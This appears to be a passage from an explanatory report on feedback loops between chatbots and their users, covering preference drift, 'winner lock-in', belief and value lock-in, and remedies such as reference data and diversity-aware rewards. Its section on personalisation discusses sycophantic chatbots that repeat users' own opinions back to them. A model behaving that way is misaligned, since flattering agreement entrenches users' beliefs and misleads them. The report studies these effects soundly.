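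This is Boyd and Richerson's runaway process with a machine taking part. The icing and the taste for it rose together because apprentices learned both from one person. Here, users learn to like what the model shows them, so the output and the taste for it rise together.

Wei and colleagues proved that, without reference data, every kind of output has a possible resting point where the model produces only that output and the users' preference matches it exactly. They call the approach to such a point "winner lock-in", and say that any item with a sufficient initial advantage will end up there. But for the theorem to apply to outputs with nothing in common, the winner must already make up at least seven eighths of what the model produces, and the users' preference must lie within 0.25 of its features. Vanilla, at 55 percent, is far outside that range, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its takeover,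 although the arithmetic shows that it happens.

Winner lock-in also requires that users can tell the items apart. If two vanilla recipes have identical features, users have no reason to favour either, and both can persist.

Wei and colleagues proved that, with enough reference data, the system has only one resting point and reaches it whatever the first model produced and whatever users first liked. In the last column of the table, vanilla and almond end up equally common, as they are in the reference data.

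This prevents a takeover, but it also means that people's original tastes have no effect on the output in the long run. At the resting point, users' preferences equal the average of what the model produces, which depends on the reference data. Users who started out liking only vanilla end up liking both sponges equally, as they would have if they had started out liking only almond. The output stays varied, but whoever picks the reference data also picks what people will come to like. In this report's terms, that is little homogenization with a good deal of entrenchment.

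### Do the experiments test the theory?

Wei and colleagues ran the loop with an image generator, again on CIFAR-10. In each round, the generator made 10,000 pictures and a formula selected 5,000 of them. The researchers then trained the generator further on 5,000 pictures, a fixed mix of selected and real ones. The sharpness was 5 and the drift rate was 0.01.

When the starting preference was for airplanes and the training sets contained no real photographs, airplanes rose from about 10 percent of the output to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When the starting preference was for cats, the output shifted toward cats instead. When real photographs made up 90 percent of each training set, the ten classes stayed close to equal for both starting preferences. With half real photographs, airplanes levelled off at about 50 percent of the output.

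Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in text when they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on news in four categories. When they started with a preference for sport and included no real articles, sport passed 90 percent within ten rounds. But GPT-2 produced the categories unevenly even when it trained only on evenly distributed real news, whereas the theory assumes that a model reproduces its training data exactly. The image generator also departed from the theory. The choice formula alone would take airplanes from 10 to about 94 percent in one round, but their share rose much more slowly in actual training. In a second kind of image generator, airplanes had reached only about 59 percent after ten rounds, and the pictures had become blurry.

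The experiments simulated users by applying a formula to a classifier's labels. They can therefore show whether the mathematical results hold when training is imperfect, but not whether real people's tastes drift the way the formula assumes.

The simulations also provide little evidence about drift itself. The simulated users began with the strongest possible preference for airplanes, and at a drift rate of 0.01 they kept about 82 percent of it after 20 rounds (0.99²⁰). A loop with fixed preferences would also have ended in airplanes, as it did for Ferbach and colleagues. Raising the drift rate to 0.3 slowed the shift to airplanes, because users first drifted towards the balanced mix that the generator was still producing. The stable runs have the same limitation. The theorem predicts the same final output and user preferences from any starting point. The outputs did become similar, but after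 20 rounds one set of users still strongly preferred airplanes and the other cats.

A better test would start with users who have almost no preference and a generator that slightly favours one class, as in the almond example. If that class became dominant, the generator's output would have created the user preference that kept it dominant.

### How much reference data is enough?

The proof of a single resting point requires

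η × (L_p + 2 × L_w) < 1

where L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ × e^(4τ). L_p limits how strongly a change in the model's output can affect the next round, and L_w does the same for a change in preferences. At a sharpness of 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109. The sum is 357, so η must be below 1/357, and the developer may use less than 0.3 percent synthetic data.

At the experiment's sharpness of 5, the sum is about 10.7 billion, so the condition allows roughly one part synthetic data in ten billion. A single synthetic picture in a training set of 5,000 would exceed that limit. The stable runs used 10 percent synthetic data, about a billion times the limit, so the theorem does not cover them.

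This doesn't make the theorem wrong. It gives a condition that is enough for stability, and its constants allow for the worst possible case, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. For two sponges with nothing in common and evenly split reference data, one can work out the true limit. Suppose vanilla is slightly ahead and users' preferences have caught up with the output. The next round of choice and retraining then multiplies the lead by about η × (1 + τ/2). The lead shrinks if

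η < 1 / (1 + τ/2)

An even split is therefore the only resting point until the synthetic share of the training data reaches two thirds at a sharpness of 1, or about 29 percent at a sharpness of 5. Both limits are far above the theorem's, and the 10 percent in the experiment would have been safe in this simpler case.

Past the limit, reference data still keeps either sponge from taking over completely. At a sharpness of 1 and 90 percent synthetic data, whichever sponge gets ahead settles at about 91 percent of the output and the other at about 9 percent. A user could still find an almond sponge, but a small rise in its popularity would not last.

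The composition of the reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues used their theory to design the cheapest reference set that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8 percent of the output or more, assuming that pictures of these classes were expensive to collect. When half the training data was real and evenly spread over the ten classes, all four fell short, at 5.9 to 7.7 percent. With the designed set, which made up only a third of the training data but cost slightly more, all four stayed above 8 percent.

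The reference data consisted almost entirely of images of frogs, horses, ships and trucks, with a few automobiles. It included no birds, cats, deer or dogs because nobody had asked to protect those categories. Using reference data to preserve a group's views would likewise require someone to decide whose views to protect.

How close real developers are to a fully closed loop probably differs between stages of training. In pretraining they are far from one, because they have large stores of text from before chatbots.

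Preference data has a weaker anchor, because developers have few comparisons from before chatbots to mix in. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the penalty for departing from the original model partly serves the same purpose as reference data. But if each new model is first trained on newer text, the original model changes too.

All of this depends on the drift rule, which is the least certain part of the theory. It assumes that people come to like whatever they see, in proportion to how often they see it, and that nothing else affects their tastes. The experiments on opinions suggest some movement of this kind over minutes or hours. Nobody has measured a drift rate over months, and the fall of "delve" suggests that once people notice some words, seeing them more can make people like them less. The theory also assumes a single preference for the whole population, which leaves out disagreement.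 Wei and colleagues sketch a version with several groups, each with its own tastes, but leave open whether the groups would converge or stay apart.

### When several models learn from one another

In the mathematical models so far, a developer trains on picks from its own AI model's users. The web contains picks from many models' users, and Zhang, Wei and Zhang show that this can reverse the effect of human choice.

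Suppose one chatbot's users like vanilla and another's like almond. Vanilla appears in 90 percent of the recipes the first group picks and 10 percent of those the second group picks. The first chatbot's developer trains it on older recipes, half of which contain vanilla, and on recipes that users have picked. If 30 percent of the picks come from the second group, 66 percent of the picks contain vanilla, and adding more of them brings the chatbot closer to what its users want. If 60 percent come from the second group, only 42 percent contain vanilla, which is less than in the older recipes, so adding more picks makes the chatbot worse for its own users.

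Zhang, Wei and Zhang tested this with two image generators, one with simulated users who preferred warm colours and one with simulated users who preferred cool ones. Half of each generator's training data was real and half was picked from generated images, some of them made by the other generator. They then gave the warm generator 2,000 extra picks per round, which raised the share of picks in its data from 50 to 60 percent. The extra picks raised its users' reward when no more than 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the cool generator, but lowered it in one setting where that share was larger. When both generators depended heavily on each other, neither produced much that its users liked, and extra picks made little difference.

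Conflicting picks are only part of the explanation, because a change in one model also alters the data that the other learns from, which in turn affects the first model in later rounds. Zhang, Wei and Zhang proved that this feedback can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of adding picks. In a simulation simple enough to solve exactly, extra picks for one model pushed the second in a direction that the second model's users liked, but those users ended up worse off when the two models were closely linked.

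Here too, the pair of models settles at a single point if real data makes up a large enough part of both training sets. But that point isn't necessarily a good one, since the warm generator in the bad setting had also settled, at a point its users liked less.

This weakens the idea that more human feedback automatically keeps models close to human wishes. A developer who collects popular AI pictures or answers from the web usually can't tell whose preferences made them popular. It also complicates winner lock-in, because with several models, the output that takes over may be one that no model's own users would have chosen. However, Zhang, Wei and Zhang keep each group's preferences fixed, and Wei and colleagues list the case of several platforms with different groups of users among their unsolved problems.

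## Whether the loop can fix a population on one belief

In winner lock-in, people's tastes drift until they like what a model keeps producing. A loop could also fix people on a belief about facts, if a chatbot repeats their own opinions to them and they mistake this for independent confirmation. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this feedback will eventually lead a population to a false belief that contrary evidence can hardly shift. They offer a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations with ChatGPT.

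### Counting the same cakes twice

In a hypothetical example, a hundred bakers want to know how long to bake a sponge. Each bakes a cake every week and tells a chatbot what she has concluded. The chatbot combines the hundred reports and gives everyone the result. A baker who has settled on 25 minutes hears something close to 25 minutes and becomes more confident, because a second source seems to agree with her. But the chatbot learned partly from her cakes, so she is counting them twice. The next week she reports her new confidence, the chatbot learns from that, and all hundred bakers count the same cakes again.

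In the mathematical version, each person measures an unknown quantity at every step, with random error. Her private estimate is the average of her measurements, and her overall belief combines that average with the model's advice. The model receives only the overall belief, so it can't separate her new evidence from its own earlier advice. Every belief has a precision, which is roughly the number of measurements its holder thinks are behind it. A listener multiplies that precision by a number called trust, so at a trust of 0.1, ten reported measurements count as one.

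Psychologists and economists knew of this mistake before chatbots. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites research on it in people under the names "correlation neglect" and "the illusion of consensus". Language models make it too, but training can reduce it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to use a record of where each report came from, though someone who asks a chatbot how long to bake a sponge gets no such record. After eight rounds of relayed reports, the models' beliefs had drifted about 90 percent less than those of models without this training.

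### The threshold

For one model and N − 1 people, Qiu and colleagues proved that beliefs reach the truth if

(N − 1) × the model's trust in each person × each person's trust in the model ≤ 1

and settle on a false value if the product is above 1. They also ran the process numerically, 15 times at each of several settings. At a product of 0.9 the beliefs approached the truth, and at 1.1 every run settled on something false.

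With N = 101 and a trust of 0.1 each way, the product is exactly 1. If each of the hundred people reports one measurement, the model counts them as ten, and each person then counts the model's ten as one. As much evidence comes back to her as she sent out. Beliefs still reach the truth in this case, though people become overconfident. A slightly different level of trust changes the outcome completely:

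| Trust each way | Product | Weight of one measurement after 10 trips round the loop | After 50 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | about 13,800 |

At 0.11, the first week's cakes eventually count thousands of times as much as this week's. As each baker keeps baking, the average of her own cakes still approaches the right time, but that average no longer affects what she believes.

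Under the theorem, the final belief is false, but it may be only slightly false. Suppose the right baking time is 25 minutes and the evidence from a single cake is typically off by 5 minutes. The errors of a hundred independent bakers mostly cancel, and at a trust of 0.11 the bakers usually settle within about ten seconds of the right time.

An early mistake that everyone shares is much more serious. If all the town's ovens run hot for the first ten weeks, the cakes from those weeks will suggest a baking time of 20 minutes. Without a chatbot, those weeks would make up 1 percent of the evidence after 1,000 weeks. With the loop at 0.11, about 61 percent of the mistake is permanent, and the bakers stay at about 22 minutes however many cakes they bake. The theorem is therefore better evidence that a loop could entrench a mistake than that it would create a large one.

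Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak, since a trust of just over 0.1 is enough for lock-in among a hundred people. In a footnote, they warn against concluding that a chatbot with a billion users is certain to cause lock-in, because people trust each member of a group less as the group grows. For example, a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

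This caveat can remove the effect of population size. If the model's trust in people is a fixed total split equally among them, so that each of a billion people gets a billionth, the number of people cancels out of the formula. Lock-in then requires each person to trust the model more than herself. Nobody has measured people's trust in the model, or the model's trust in people, in these units.

The theorem also covers people who differ in how much they trust the model, provided that trust changes slowly. Whether a population passes the threshold depends on the sum, over everyone, of the model's trust in a person times that person's trust in the model. Ten devoted users could therefore push a town of a hundred past it, even if the other ninety almost ignore the chatbot. The ninety would end up with the false belief too, because the model's stated confidence grows without limit and eventually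 outweighs any fixed amount of distrust. This is hard to believe of real people, since a baker would probably start to doubt a chatbot that claimed to know the results of a trillion cakes.

Personalised chatbots wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. With a single user, N − 1 is 1, so the product of the two trust levels must exceed 1 for the loop to fix a belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how one person could get stuck on a belief. People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already think, and a chatbot can produce it on demand. They then fail to allow for how one-sided that evidence is.

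### A loop in which trust can't snowball

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar loop with different assumptions. Each person gets only one piece of evidence, at the start. People then repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to with an AI's summary of everyone's beliefs, which the AI keeps updating. The weights in each average add up to 1, so confidence can't keep building on itself. Everyone always ends up with the same belief, with or without AI, and the question is how close that belief comes to the average of all the original evidence.

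Even without AI, the belief a population settles on can give some people's evidence too much weight. Suppose two thirds of the bakers live in one town and a third in another, and each baker is five times as likely to talk to any given baker from her own town as to one from the other. The larger town's evidence then has 76 percent of the influence on the final belief, although the town has only 67 percent of the bakers. An AI that trains on current beliefs learns this distortion and feeds it back to both towns.

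Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether developers could weight the training data so that the AI did better than no AI across a range of conditions, from moderately to very separate towns and from light to heavy use. If the AI updates slowly enough, some weights work. If it updates too fast, essentially none do. Separate AI systems for separate topics always helped, provided that each system learned from the people who knew its topic and had its greatest influence on those same people.

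Because no new evidence arrives after the start, this model can produce a wrong consensus but can't show whether people would correct it. It supports the worry about accuracy but doesn't address entrenchment.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated a population of 100 agents, each played by the language model GPT-4.1 nano. The agents held opinions on statements from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. One statement was that people would remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, as having failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. Each round, every agent consulted an authority, played by the same model, that could read all the agents' opinions. The agent then updated its opinion, following an instruction about how much to trust the authority.

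Another model scored each opinion from 0 at one extreme to 1 at the other. On Ginsburg, the agents began in two opposing camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them were close to 0.9. The agents also converged on the other three topics, at either about 0.9 or about 0.1.

The researchers didn't retrain any model. The authority read the group's opinions in its instructions, whereas a real developer has to collect data, train a successor and release it. The instructions also encouraged agreement and extreme opinions. The researchers told the authority to choose one of the opinions already in the group, told the agents that the authority was an expert, and forbade the agents to answer that the issue was complex.

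Language models may also be too ready to agree with one another. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on entrenchment in reasoning, cites evidence that models may follow a group's majority at the expense of the truth. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared discussions among models with human discussions of the same six Reddit questions, at equal length. The human discussions were more diverse, scoring 0.51 on the paper's measure against 0.37 for the models. A group of copies of one model might therefore converge on one view when a human group of the same size would still disagree.

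The agents also never encountered new evidence about Ginsburg or anything else, so the simulation shows homogenization but did not test whether they would keep their final opinions when shown good evidence against them. Qiu and colleagues say future simulations should test this.

### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. Their version contained 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. They removed 97,809 that looked like automated requests and had a language model list the concepts that each remaining conversation mentioned or implied. They arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, grouping specific concepts under broader clusters. The main analysis used the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality,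 politics or religion.

To measure diversity, they considered pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster that contained both:

diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / cluster size) / log(tree size)

In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a cluster of a thousand, the average ratio would be 1,000 and diversity would be 0.5. If every pair shared only the whole tree, diversity would be 1.

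Qiu and colleagues then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a GPT model. Most other influences, such as gradual changes in the site's users, should alter the trend smoothly. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data, two for GPT-3.5-turbo and one for GPT-4. But at the later GPT-3.5-turbo switch, four of the five alternative measures showed no statistically significant change, and one of those four pointed upward.

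The trends over the whole year were also mixed, with the diversity of value-laden concepts falling in conversations with GPT-4 but rising in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some specialised tasks from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the difference for value-laden concepts.

The site's mix of users might also have changed, so the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for date, language, message length and other factors. In the main analysis, which covered 181 people, diversity fell with each additional version change (p = 0.07). If version changes had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 7 percent of the time, which is above the usual cut-off of 5 percent. All six variants of the analysis showed a decline, but only two had p-values below that cut-off.

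### Topics, beliefs and timing

The topics people type to a chatbot are a poor guide to what they believe. If a hundred bakers ask whether butter or oil makes a better sponge, their topics have almost no diversity, even if half of them firmly prefer butter and half oil. Someone may ask about abortion because she feels strongly about it or because she has an essay due. The measure also counts concepts that a message only implies. In an example from the researchers' instructions, asking about "reality shifting", the supposed practice of moving one's mind to another reality, adds "conspiracy theory" to a person's list of concepts.

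*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that WildChat's users differed from users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and warned that results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. It also cites research by Zhu and colleagues, who found that WildChat users' opening messages become more similar over time. This may be because people settle into a few familiar uses. That would happen gradually, so it explains a slow decline better than a sudden change on the day of a switch.

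Even if a new version did cause such a change, that would be evidence only that models affect what people write. For a loop, the new version must also differ from the old one because it learned from people whom the old one had influenced. A version that is better at writing code, or that declines to discuss politics more often, will attract different requests even if those differences have another cause. Qiu and colleagues describe their results as early-stage evidence and say they aren't yet certain why diversity fell. They think AI companies are in the best position to find out, because the companies could randomly assign users to different versions.

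Such a trial could also test for entrenchment by giving people good evidence against one of their beliefs after several months of use. If the hypothesis is right, people who used a model trained on users' opinions should change their minds less than the others.

### From facts to values

The bakers can be wrong about how long to bake a sponge because there is a roughly right time. It is less clear what people would be wrong about if they all came to value loyalty over honesty. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), aligning an AI with the right values means estimating objective moral facts if they exist, or following the right procedure if people construct values by reasoning.

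On the first view, the theorem could apply to values, but only if people's independent moral judgments are right on average, as the bakers' cakes are. There is historical reason to doubt that they are. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, even a perfect average of independent opinions would have supported it. On the second view, there is no true value for people to get wrong, but they could still skip the reasoning that was supposed to justify their values. They might hear their own opinion from a chatbot, count it as a second opinion, and stop thinking about the question.

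The argument that a belief can persist applies more easily to values than the argument that it can be false, because people can give early opinions too much weight whether or not those opinions have a right answer. Experiments provide little evidence about how long such effects last for values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking with a chatbot moved people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily.

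Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model values directly. They first assume that there is an optimal set of values for current conditions, which changes as, for example, a farming society becomes an industrial one. People learn from experience and move towards it. Each person also has an AI assistant that keeps a running average of her past values and pulls her back towards that average. If conditions change at a steady speed, she lags behind by

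(speed of change / her learning rate) × (1 + assistant's influence / assistant's updating rate)

At the paper's default settings, the assistant's influence and its updating rate are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles its user's lag. With an influence of 0.5, she is six times as far behind as she would be without the assistant. She may not notice, because people in this model judge an assistant by how well it matches their values, and hers is out of date in the same way she is. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

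Many people would object to the idea of an optimal set of values, so the paper also considers a society that partly makes its own norms. Outside pressures push the norms in some direction, but the norms also move towards what people currently value. If norms respond to people as fast as people respond to norms, society changes at half the speed of the outside pressure without assistants, at a third with the default assistants, and at a seventh when the assistants' influence is 0.5. The paper calls this double stagnation. Whether it is bad depends on the direction of the outside pressure.

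These assistants could entrench values without making people alike, because each one pulls its user towards her own past values. An assistant does harm by updating too slowly, because it keeps reflecting values its user no longer holds. By contrast, the AI studied by Acemoglu and colleagues did harm by updating too fast. It gave everyone a summary of the whole population's beliefs, so fast updating quickly fed the majority's excess influence back to the population.

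### The argument over value lock-in

Philosophers worried about value lock-in before anyone modelled it with chatbots. William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares society to molten glass, which people can shape now but which may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of the book's claims contentious: that society is fairly easy to shape now, that people can influence its future values, and that flexible periods tend to give way to rigid ones.

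MacAskill restates the concern in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that values changed in the past partly because the people who held them died, couldn't choose the next generation's values, and couldn't build institutions that reliably kept to their aims. Advanced AI could remove these limits. A dominant government could have an AI enforce its constitution and use stored copies of the original AI to check that later versions hadn't drifted. If its power was secure for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more.

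Values could be locked in without a dictator. People who can design the minds of future beings may give those beings the moral views of the day, and moral progress may depend on newcomers who form their own views. This comes closest to the machine culture loop, in which later models take their standards partly from earlier ones. But MacAskill is mostly concerned with people who deliberately make their values last, whereas in the lock-in hypothesis everyone may want the truth and still get stuck on one belief. Evidence for one kind of lock-in is therefore little evidence for the other.

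MacAskill also finds "lock-in" hard to define. If it means a state that nobody can leave, it excludes one of the cases that worry him most, a regime whose rulers could change their values but never will. He prefers a definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that makes lock-in a matter of degree. They count something as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run.

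It also leaves open whether lock-in is bad, and there is a good case for some stability. Most people would be happy for the ban on slavery to last forever. MacAskill himself points out that refusing to lock in one's values might seem reckless, since a fascist regime could take over later. Tomašev and colleagues add that a strong pull towards the past provides consistency when conditions change slowly, and that resisting a social change is sometimes morally necessary. They also discuss the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that a person whose values change should give weight to her past, present and future selves. This counts against an assistant that either knows only her past or forgets it.

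MacAskill notes that a fascist can make the same argument about liberal democracy. If everyone with power acts on it, the values that last will be those of whoever had power at the right moment. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to MacAskill's remedy, a central power that could halt change for a while and limit competition between values. A power that strong might be able to lock in its own values. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) argues that rejecting lock-in of a single set of values isn't enough if one shows little sensitivity to people who seriously disagree.

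Whether a lasting value is a concern depends largely on why it lasts. One baker uses butter because she has tried oil several times and can explain what she disliked about it. Another uses butter because everyone she asks recommends it, including a chatbot that learned from her and her neighbours. Their habits may be equally stable, but only the first baker's reason would stop applying if a better oil came along. Someone who wants the ban on slavery to last can still object to a loop that makes people certain slavery is wrong by repeating their own opinions to them, because in an earlier century the same loop would have made people just as certain that slavery was right.

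## What pushes the other way: avoidance, outside evidence and design choices

Podcasters began to say "delve" less once it became a well-known sign of AI writing, so people don't absorb everything a model repeats. People also invent new customs and can check some claims against the world, while developers can train models to give more varied answers. These forces affect different links in the loop, and a few weaken one link while strengthening another.

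### Avoiding the sound of a chatbot

In September 2026 *Nature* ran a feature on whether AI is making culture and thought more uniform. China's Science and Technology Daily covered the feature in *AI与人* (刘, 2026), which reports that more and more people deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. 刘 attributes this to a wish to be distinctive, which grows when people fear that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's.

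Avoidance first affects which words people pick up from AI and use in their own writing. If raters share the dislike, they will mark down answers that contain the word, and the avoidance will carry over to the next model. The loop can therefore remove a habit as well as spread one. The burden falls on writers rather than developers, including writers who liked "meticulous" long before ChatGPT and now risk sounding like it.

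People who never use a chatbot could still feel pressure to speak and reason like those who do. The Brighter Side's *AI chatbots are standardizing how people speak, write, and think* describes a 2026 opinion paper by Sourati and colleagues. Sourati says that if many people around him spoke and reasoned in a certain way, he would feel pressure to do the same because it would seem more credible.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model the choice as a game. Each writer decides how far to move from her own style towards the model's. In the simplest case, where all writers have the same priorities, she moves by

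(b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

where b is the benefit of sounding polished, θ is the value of standing out from other writers, and c is the cost of departing from her own style. (If θ is larger than b, she doesn't move at all.) With b at 2 and the others at 1, everyone moves halfway. But a writer's distinctive style also helps other writers stand out, which she ignores when she chooses. Counting that benefit doubles θ, and the best choice for the group is then not to move at all. Refusing to conform doesn't protect a writer either, since she has less to stand out from as the others become alike. The benefits and costs are invented, so the game shows only that people who value variety could still choose too little of it.

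People probably don't avoid chatbots' opinions the way they avoid words like "delve", because no opinion marks a text as a chatbot's in the same way. Someone can delete the telltale words from a chatbot's essay and publish its argument unchanged, which also makes the text harder to detect later. A few positions may become known as typical of chatbots, such as concluding that both sides have a point. People who avoid those positions might adopt more extreme views than they otherwise would, which would be another way for chatbots to influence them.

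刘 also reports that a slanted writing assistant still affected people's opinions weeks later. That would matter a great deal if true, but the report seems to describe the experiments on social media and the death penalty, in which the weeks passed before the writing task, not after it.

### New variety on a smaller scale

Alberto Acerbi, an anthropologist who co-wrote the 2023 machine culture proposal, is less worried about uniformity. According to 刘, he points out that globalisation has reduced some large-scale kinds of diversity, such as the number of languages, but new small-scale cultures have kept appearing.

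*A Self-Organized Tower of Babel* (Noronha and Kaneko, 2025) models one possible reason. It simulates speakers on a grid, each with a language represented as a string of ones and zeros. Separate languages persist in the model, whereas one might expect everyone to end up with the same language if people used it only to communicate. Local cooperation draws speakers into a common group, but global competition splits large groups into smaller ones. Teenagers' slang may work a little like this, since it helps friends understand one another but stops setting them apart once their parents use it.

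Acerbi's argument is a good reason to doubt that all culture will become the same. It is less reassuring about what disappears, because a new set of internet jokes doesn't replace a lost language in which people could discuss everything. Past subcultures formed among people who learned mostly from one another, but members of a new one may all consult the same few chatbots. They could differ in slang and music but share a chatbot's assumptions about how to raise children. The argument also gives little reason to worry less about entrenchment, since a small group can be as hard to persuade as a large one.

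Nobody chooses which variety survives this way, and customs that no group cares to keep up will vanish. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) study whether competition between groups could help in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They distinguish people who use AI to complement their own work from people who use it as a substitute. For example, a town whose bakers still experiment might make better cakes than one whose bakers copy a chatbot, and other towns might then imitate it. This would work only if the towns stayed separate enough for the difference to show.

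### Personalised models and the Tower of Babel

Giving everyone a different chatbot might reduce homogenization, but it could also divide people. Brinkmann and colleagues named this danger after the Tower of Babel, the biblical story in which God scatters a united humanity and confuses its language. In their scenario, AI models adapt to each user's view of the world and reinforce it, until people no longer have enough in common to talk to one another. *Filter Babel* (2026) extends the idea to media generated for a single person. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* adds that such personal worlds might serve companies' interests more than their users'.

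Personalisation does preserve differences in the model by Thejaswi and colleagues. Let λ be how strongly writers follow their chatbots, and ρ the share of each chatbot's feedback that comes from its own user, with the rest coming from everybody. The fraction of the original difference between two writers that survives is

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

With λ at 0.8, 20 percent of the difference remains without personalisation, and 33 percent remains when ρ is 0.5. With full personalisation all of it remains, because each chatbot ends up writing just like its user. In a simulation of 100 writers, the paper's measure of diversity rose from 0.057 without personalisation to 0.171 with full personalisation.

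The model covers only style and assumes that each writer's preferred style never changes, so it can't show people becoming surer of their views, but a simple calculation can. Suppose one baker is 60 percent sure that butter makes the better sponge, and another is 60 percent sure that oil does. Each has a chatbot that agrees with her once a week, and she treats each agreement as a new opinion from someone who is right 60 percent of the time. Her estimated odds of being right start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and each week multiplies them by 1.5. After ten weeks they are about 86 to 1, so each baker is about 99 percent sure of her original view.

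The bakers' views have become more entrenched but not more alike. A survey would still find one baker who prefers butter and one who prefers oil. At the start, a single contrary opinion of the same weight would have left either of them undecided, but now it would take eleven. The example assumes that the bakers never notice they are hearing their own opinions repeated, though some people may notice.

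Personalised models could also differ less than they seem to. The Brighter Side reports that Sourati and colleagues argue such fixes may be shallow if the training data still overrepresents a narrow part of the world. Two users might then each get answers that match their own politics, but the same default advice on any subject where they hadn't expressed a view.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but accepts that it could weaken common knowledge. It proposes bounded personalisation, with explicit requirements for diversity. Someone would have to set the bounds. Users could do it themselves, but a user who likes hearing agreement has little reason to ask for less.

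### Evidence that doesn't pass through taste

Models can also learn from results that don't depend on what people write or like. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and the rules of Go determined the winner of each. A program can check a mathematical proof, and an experiment can show whether a drug works. Training on such results weakens the last link of the loop, because the signal for the next model no longer depends on raters whom an earlier model may have influenced. People can also use this evidence to reject a chatbot's claim, which reduces uptake.

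Human taste still affects which questions get asked. Experiments cost money, while checking a sum costs almost nothing, so developers have a reason to concentrate on skills that a program can score. Experimental results also settle few disputes about values. Even if a trial showed that shorter school holidays raise test scores, people would still have to judge whether the higher scores are worth the lost time off.

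The evidence also has to reach the model separately from people's opinions. In the lock-in theorem by Qiu, He and colleagues, the chatbot learns only the bakers' conclusions, which are partly based on its own earlier advice. If each baker reported only what her own cakes showed, the chatbot would count every cake once, and confidence couldn't build on itself.

### Records of where data came from

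Records of origin could do something similar for training data. A record might include a text's date and whether a model drafted or edited it. Companies can also watermark their models' writing with a statistical pattern in word choice. Brinkmann and colleagues warned in 2023 that not everyone might adopt watermarks, and one popular model without them would leave a lot of text unmarked.

Such records would help developers leave out text that comes straight from a model, or give it less weight. But this could also remove people's own writing, since many who write in a second language use a chatbot to correct their grammar.

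Like AI detectors, records don't capture influence that passes through people. A recipe that someone writes herself counts as human work, no matter what she learned from a chatbot. For ratings, a better record would include which chatbots an annotator uses and how often. A developer could then check whether heavy users rate differently from light users, though the two groups probably differ in other ways, and annotators would have to give up some privacy. The date alone is easy to record and quite informative, because hardly anyone who wrote or rated before late 2022 had used a modern chatbot.

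### Rewarding answers for being different

Ordinary preference training rewards each answer by itself, so a model can earn a high reward by giving the same good answer every time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method called DARLING, short for diversity-aware reinforcement learning, that changes the reward:

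1. The model writes several answers to one request.
2. A classifier, trained on human judgments, decides which answers mean the same thing.
3. Each answer gets a diversity score, the share of the other answers that differ from it.
4. The training program multiplies this score by the reward model's score for quality.
5. Answers with an above-average product become more likely, and the rest less likely.

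In the paper's example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so it scores 2/3, while the remaining jokes score 1. With made-up quality scores, the result might be:

| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bug joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| Second bug joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
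| Good joke on another subject | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Poor joke on a third subject | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Scoring on quality alone puts the bug jokes furthest above average, so training would favour them most. When the score is quality multiplied by difference, the good joke on another subject gains most. The poor joke still loses because its difference from the others doesn't make up for its low quality.

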